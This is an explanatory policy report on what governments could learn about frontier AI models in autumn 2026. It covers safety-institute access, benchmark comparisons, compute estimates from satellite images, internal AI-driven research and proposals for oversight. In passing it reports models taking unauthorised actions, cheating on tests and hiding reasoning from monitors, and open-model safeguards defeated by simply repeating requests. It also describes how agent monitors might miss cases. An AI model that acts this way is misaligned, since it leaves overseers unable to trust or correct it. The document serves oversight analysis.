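On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only and did not give AISI access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

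AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI still received some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This was a fair point about hacking ability, since one company's best model gives some idea of what its rivals' models can do, but it applies less to behaviour. Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions in AISI's July incident, and testing an OpenAI model would not have shown whether Anthropic had fixed the problem in Mythos 5.1.

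On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official said the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

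The stated reason has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in common software, every extra organisation that holds it is another place from which it could leak. The policy is also consistent with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra if American officials had finished with that model first. But a delay has a downside for the American side, because AISI finds weaknesses that companies can fix before release.

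On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the change to lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google was not one of the companies in the reported request, so his statement did not show that AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1.

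### Access at another government's discretion

In September the obstacle was a foreign government, whereas British critics had mostly worried that a company would refuse to cooperate with AISI. The law MPs want would let Britain deal with an unwilling company, but a company could not obey it if American law forbade the transfer. That had already happened in June, when the export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that, more widely, decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

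The delay was short. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and at METR's latest doubling time, a 40-day-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.3. The more lasting problem is that Britain cannot count on getting the next model. Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further and wrote that any British AI strategy that depends on AISI for more than two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain apparently got the policy reversed within three weeks of its becoming public, which is some evidence against his view. But few other countries have an institute whose help American companies would miss.

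### Governments without a large institute

Germany's federal office for information security talked to Anthropic about Mythos in spring 2026. The conversations gave it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission's AI Office was also in touch with Anthropic, through the EU's Code of Practice, but did not say whether it had access to the model. In September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had already replaced that model with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, so the agency's first results would describe the older version.

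A South Korean official told MLex in July that American influence over AI releases had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes. Those institutes share ways to measure AI through an international network, which has published a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST. Good methods make a small institute's tests more reliable, but they don't give it access to models.

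Most governments rely on companies' safety documents, the findings AISI chooses to publish, the international scientific reports and private evaluators such as METR. They can also buy access once a model is on sale. A health ministry in a small country can learn from these sources that a new model is good at breaking into networks, but probably not which of its hospitals' systems are most exposed.

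### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings. To check for errors in its set-up, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result.

CAISI used nine tests in five fields and committed to the full set in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made American models look best.

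| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Anyone | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | Anyone | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Anyone | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | A few outsiders at most | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
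| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | CAISI's selection from a training platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. The chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 13 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

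CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched American models that were two months old. A model can do better on public tests because its training data included the answers, or because its developer reported the most flattering results. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but an official who looked only at the science and mathematics scores would have missed most of the gap.

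The evaluation also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models on both cost and performance.

### How far open models trail on hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI matched each open model with the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks.

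| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones, a simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with models 4 months older | Got as far as a model almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Level with a model 5 months older | Did worse than a weaker closed model 7 months older |

AISI summarised the gap as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro does not contradict AISI's estimate, because CAISI averaged over five fields.

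The gap gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run today's best hacking models without safeguards. AISI easily got past the safeguards on the open models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough. The open model is also cheaper to run. At list prices, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

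All the closed models that AISI matched with open ones came out before Mythos Preview's large jump in April, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat that jump as quickly. Some evidence came within weeks, in the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published on 23 July. The Chinese model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview. It was much less reliable than the best American models, averaging 17 of the 32 steps to their 28.5. It also never managed the most serious kind of attack in a set of 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. But if its true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

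The two institutes published this assessment four days before the deadline that Moonshot AI, the model's developer, had set for releasing the weights. They could test the model early because Moonshot had been offering it online since 16 July. The way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a few tests, but defenders got a warning before the weights became public.

### Why these tests miss unreleased foreign models

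A comparison of released models measures the gap between what two countries' companies have chosen to release. Suppose that Chinese models match American ones g months after the American release, that American companies keep a model for a months before releasing it, and that Chinese companies keep theirs for c months. The gap between the best models inside the companies is then

g + a − c

If China's public models trail the best foreign ones by six months, and foreign companies release their models three months after building them, the true gap is eight months when Chinese companies release after one month, but four when they release after five. A foreign government can measure the gap between public models. It may learn something about release delays from its own companies or its allies, but it has almost no way to measure the delay in China. A Chinese company could also keep its best model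 closed, or give an army a version trained further on secret data.

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, describes how this affects American debate in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington still ask whether China has a secret advantage. Qian considers this anxiety more psychological than factual, and thinks much of the evidence cited for a Chinese lead shows ambitions rather than achievements. Qian is probably right about the evidence, but better tests of released models will not settle the question, because the fear is about models that outsiders cannot test.

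### Estimating computing power from satellite images

Governments and researchers can learn something about a foreign company's future models from the computers it has. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power at a large AI data centre that Huawei, China's biggest maker of AI chips, runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images and estimated the computing power from the cooling equipment on the roofs.

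| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which finished buildings hold AI chips? | Number, type and size of cooling units | Four, with capacity for 286 megawatts of computing equipment |
| Which are running? | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | Three |
| Which chips do they hold? | Estimated Huawei sales, plus four months for delivery and installation | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B |
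| How much computing is that? | Huawei's statements about performance; one 910C is worth 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 | About 81,000 H100-equivalents |

The images show only the buildings, the cooling units and signs of operation. The number of chips is inferred, and nobody at Epoch AI has seen inside the buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that about 76% of the server space is in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. Other evidence supports the power estimate. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

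Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Horinger's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Its central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The interval runs from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, if the figure for Colossus 2 is treated as exact, so Horinger is far smaller despite the large uncertainty. The latest images Epoch AI relied on were from August, about 11 weeks before the estimate was published. This is a minor problem because the buildings take about two years to finish.

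National totals are much harder to estimate, because companies smuggle chips and rent computers abroad that don't appear in satellite images of China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every likely source and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate ChinaTalk estimate started with the computing China's AI services need, about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that 20% of all chips were in use at any time, which also gives 2.8 million. But its author considered 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the agreement may be luck.

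The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, including about a million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute also calculated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A government that judged Chinese models by China's chips alone would have expected a much wider gap.

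Leaks can fill in some details. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors about the company's computers and how it trains its models. Founders have reasons to impress investors, so such statements need checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checked several of the claims against technical papers and supply data.

### What is public about intelligence agencies

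ChinaTalk hoped the US government had a better secret estimate. It may well have one, but outsiders cannot tell. The CIA set up separate mission centres for China and technology in October 2021, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite images for the whole government. Neither agency has published an account of what it knows about Chinese models.

When governments make their conclusions public, they usually leave out the evidence. In their annual threat assessment for 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, a goal China had published in 2017. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and trying to get round export controls. The official cited Chinese procurement records for part of this but did not explain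 how the government knew the rest. Britain's NCSC says its assessments of AI and cyberattacks combine classified intelligence with industry and academic sources. Readers can see the NCSC's judgements and how confident it is in them, but cannot tell what came from classified intelligence.

In principle, an intercepted message or a source inside a company could reveal an unreleased model, which no test or satellite image can do. An intelligence agency would still need people who could judge whether a reported result was important. No public case shows an agency discovering a foreign frontier model before its release. In the best-documented theft, a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, stole trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. He had been planning his own company in China,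 and the public evidence does not show that Chinese intelligence directed him.

### How China's government learns about Chinese companies

China has required checks on public chatbots since August 2023. Under its interim rules on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By the end of March 2025, the administration had listed 346 such services. Companies that build a product on a model already on the list register with a local office through a simpler process.

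A technical standard from 2024 sets out the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also check samples of its training data. Officials also test models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting long lists of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

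Chinese officials therefore have a right to information before a model is released, which British and American officials lack. But the standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights, so officials learn little about whether a model that passes can break into a network. The interim rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they don't cover internal use. The American and European rules partly leave it out too.

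The Chinese government also has more technical sources. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, and in 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities, including hacking and helping with biological weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry, also tests commercial models. In February 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly as a counterpart to foreign institutes such as AISI. Its members may share results with ministries, but the association has published no account of testing a company's unreleased model.

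Officials sometimes sit on company boards. In 2021 a state-backed firm took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The public does not know whether such directors see test results or pass them on.

China's leaders also hear from experts directly. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top group of about two dozen officials, holds regular study sessions with invited speakers. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke to it about AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. State media reported Xi Jinping's remarks but not the lectures. DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model. The following month, he met Xi at a gathering of business leaders. Foreign governments saw the attendance lists, but there is no public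 record of what he told either man about models still in development.

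## What governments learn about unreleased models, autumn 2026

The US government knows more about American AI companies than Chinese ones, but it still knows little about unreleased models. Most official tests happen shortly before release, when the company's staff may already have been using the model for months. In autumn 2026, governments learned more about this period of internal use, and companies volunteered nearly all of the new information.

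### Why a test before release comes late

A test just before release shows officials what customers will be able to do with a model, but by then the model may already have helped build its successors. Some dangers also exist before release. Thieves could steal the weights, and *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives the examples of staff misusing a model and agents pursuing goals the company did not intend.

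The oldest of Anthropic's three recent unreleased models finished training in July, according to The Indian Express, so it was more than three months old when METR published its review of the company on 5 November. At METR's latest growth rate, AI time horizons increase about 1.8-fold in that time.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the figure is even roughly right, unreleased models were speeding up the development of their successors.

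Anthropic's own publications were out of date. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times. About six weeks before METR's review, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

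Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and the company decides for itself whether it has reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, though she was not describing the review's official conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate company analysis that would cover this question, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

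### What employees told Axios

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more capable than their public ones and were struggling to control them. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the two main worries were that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

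Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having such models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The report is good evidence that many insiders were worried, but officials can't use it to measure the gap, because its sources were anonymous and it included no test scores to compare with those of public models. Mathematical proofs are firmer evidence, because anyone with the right training can check them without access to the model. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.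 Few other abilities leave this kind of public evidence, and officials can't tell from a proof whether the model obeys its instructions.

Members of Congress reacted to the article much as other readers did. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz said it would be indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Their response suggests Congress had no regular source of its own for this information.

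### How Anthropic measures its use of AI

Anthropic has published two kinds of figures on how much of its development work Claude does, and the simpler kind covers code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In an October securities filing, the company put Claude's share of code contributions for September at over 90%.

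These percentages count trivial code as well as important code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Engineers may also spend much more time deciding what to build and reviewing Claude's code than they would have spent typing it.

In September the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3 AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the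 company calculated the index:

1. It took a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged these into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed categories.
3. It had Claude research how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
4. It had a separate copy of Claude assign a level on the scale.

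By this method, 26% of the work in August was at AL4, meaning that Claude "led" it, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

An outsider cannot repeat the calculation without the company's internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The jump from under 1% may also overstate the underlying change. If Claude was just below AL4 on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them up to AL4 at once.

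The index also does not measure speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose the 26% represents a share of working time. Even if Claude did that part instantly, the company would be only about 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the rest, as it probably did. The formula also helps to explain why staff can report much larger gains than the company achieves. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right about 55% of the work and the other 45% took as long as before, the company would move only twice as fast.

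METR considered the polls very weak evidence. It had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. A minister who read only Anthropic's summary could not have found the mistake.

Anthropic also published figures on oversight and computing, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people looked at about 50 of them. In one week of July, about 6% of research and development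 computing went to safety work.

These facts are useful to a government because they cover the models that staff use, not only those on sale. But a low rate of blocks could mean either that agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and only someone who can examine the missed cases can tell which. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and to have evaluators from several outside organisations check them from inside the company.

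### Who heard about the cryptography findings, and when

In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods now used to keep messages, payments and passwords secret. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. According to the companies' joint statement, which OpenAI published on 5 December, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

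Leading AI companies told the US government about discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems before the public heard of them. The companies say they did so promptly, but they have not published exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. The public heard on Wednesday 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) announced the disclosures. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported.

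Some companies had more information than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. The United States briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

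| When in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Date not published | US government | The weaknesses, directly from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By early December | NCSC | Enough from the US government to confirm that they were real |
| 2 December | The public and governments without a briefing | AI companies had found something that affected some systems in use |
| 5 December | The public | OpenAI and Anthropic had each found mathematical weaknesses with unreleased models |

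The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They have restricted access to the findings and consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. This secrecy is easy to defend, because attackers could use the details before organisations had replaced the affected systems. But a government without a briefing could not check which of its systems were most exposed, and could only follow the general advice to switch to the new standards. The US government's role in deciding what to publish also gave it some control over what its allies learned, as it had over AISI's access to models in September.

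Secrecy will protect these systems only for a while, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, others probably can too. Nobody has published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail at finding flaws in cryptography, but a gap like the one AISI measured for hacking would leave defenders little time. American and British officials had been aiming to finish the switch by the start of 2031, but OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to complete theirs in the first half of 2027.

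The state laws on critical safety incidents do not cover a mathematical discovery that has harmed nobody, so the companies did not have to report any of this. They had reasons to come forward anyway, since their own systems used the same cryptography. A company with less money or a worse relationship with the government might have waited.

The government also had limited control over whether the research continued. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' joint statement suggests they continued at least some testing. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

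### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

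The AI accord has four layers of control. US officials and the companies that signed the accord set dates for these layers on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates.

| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
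| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receives reports from the internal team and auditor, and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aims to meet by 31 January |

The Accord could produce information much earlier than the government's review of unreleased models for hacking ability, because it covers models during training, which the review usually cannot do. But the auditors report to the board committee, and the Accord does not require the committee to send their findings to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common way of testing. Even if every company shared its audit, officials might therefore struggle to compare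 them.

If the dates hold, officials should know by the end of January that each company has a team, an auditor and some minimum standards, but they may not know what the auditors found. The arrangement might still prevent accidents, because an auditor who discovers a weak test environment can get the board to have it fixed. Under the Accord, an auditor might have told OpenAI's directors about the irregular activity of May 2026 in time to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but the government would have had no more right to be told than before.

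The administration will also get a report from its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines. It could describe what the companies have set up, but auditors hired in late December will have had little time to find anything.

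The group may learn more from other parts of the government. If it can see unpublished test results from the NSA and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and combine them with what companies disclose, it could give the president a fuller account than any single agency could. Congress and other countries will benefit only if the administration shares the results.

### Proposals for learning earlier

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways for governments to learn about models before they are ready for release. The proposals differ in what a government would receive and how much it would have to trust the company.

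| Proposal | What companies would share | Who would receive it | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before and during training | Plans, compute, safeguards and early test results | A government agency | Leaked plans; officials favouring or punishing a company |
| Audits with deep access | Internal models, data, incident records and interviews | Outside evaluators, who would send findings to the company, a government or both | High cost; redactions; auditors who depend on the company |
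| Reports on research automation | How much work AI does and how much faster development has become | Governments and perhaps the public | Flattering measures; clues that help rivals go faster |
| Technical verification | Records of chip use, power and saved versions of a model | Inspectors | Costly equipment; exposed data centres or trade secrets |

Reports on training would give the earliest warning. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI plans, METR suggested that officials prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain scale, and to oversee companies' safety and security plans. A company could also let officials test saved versions of a model during training. If they tested monthly, their newest result would be at most about a month old, plus the time needed for testing. At METR's latest growth rate, a month-old figure is too low by a factor of only about 1.2. But later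 training often adds abilities, so a low early score would not prove that the finished model was safe.

Early reports also create a political risk. A government that knows a company's plans could delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety, or share the plans with a favoured rival. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives American companies some reason to worry about this. Sending the reports to a small technical office whose staff are barred from sharing them for other purposes would reduce the risk, although it could also recreate CAISI's problem of knowing a lot but having little influence.

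Audits provide better evidence because the auditor can question staff and compare their answers with the records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published. A government could ask for those private reports without requiring the companies to publish them.

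This would have helped with METR's heavily redacted November review. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. The risk of helping rivals was a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a few officials with secure computers. The remaining objection is that officials might leak it or spies might steal it from them.

Deep audits are slow and require staff who are hard to find. METR's review of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. At that pace, one team would need more than a year to review five companies, and its first findings would be badly out of date by the end. Evaluators who stay inside each company, as Anthropic plans, would keep their knowledge current. But they would work alongside the people they are supposed to criticise and could lose their access if the company ended the arrangement.

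Reports on research automation would take less work because companies already collect much of the data. In 2025, METR recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. Anthropic wants other developers to publish figures like its own, but a government would learn more if every company used the same definitions and people checked a random sample of the AI's ratings. Officials would also need an estimate of how much faster development had become, because they can't work that out from the share of tasks AI leads.

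Technical verification means checking a company's statements against evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose a company reports one training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second on average. The run should take about 29 days. If the chip and power records show all the chips running at that rate for 58 days, the company used an equal amount of computing on something it did not report. The extra work might have been another model, thousands of small experiments or a service for customers. Inspectors would need to know more about the work to tell which, and that would increase the risk to trade secrets.

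Verification would matter most if companies or countries agreed to slow down, because a company that slowed down would want proof that its rivals had done the same. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September, but that Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Records of computing are much less useful than access to a model for a government that only wants to know what the newest models can do.

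None of the four methods would have guaranteed that the US government heard about the cryptography weaknesses. A report on training would not have mentioned an ability that nobody had discovered yet, and a visiting auditor might have been looking at something else. A more direct solution is to require companies to tell the government within a few days when a test reveals a specified dangerous ability, whether or not they intend to release the model. But like the reporting schemes proposed in 2023 and 2024, such a rule could discourage a company from running the test. METR has raised the same concern about wider disclosure, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The government might therefore have to make some of the tests compulsory too.
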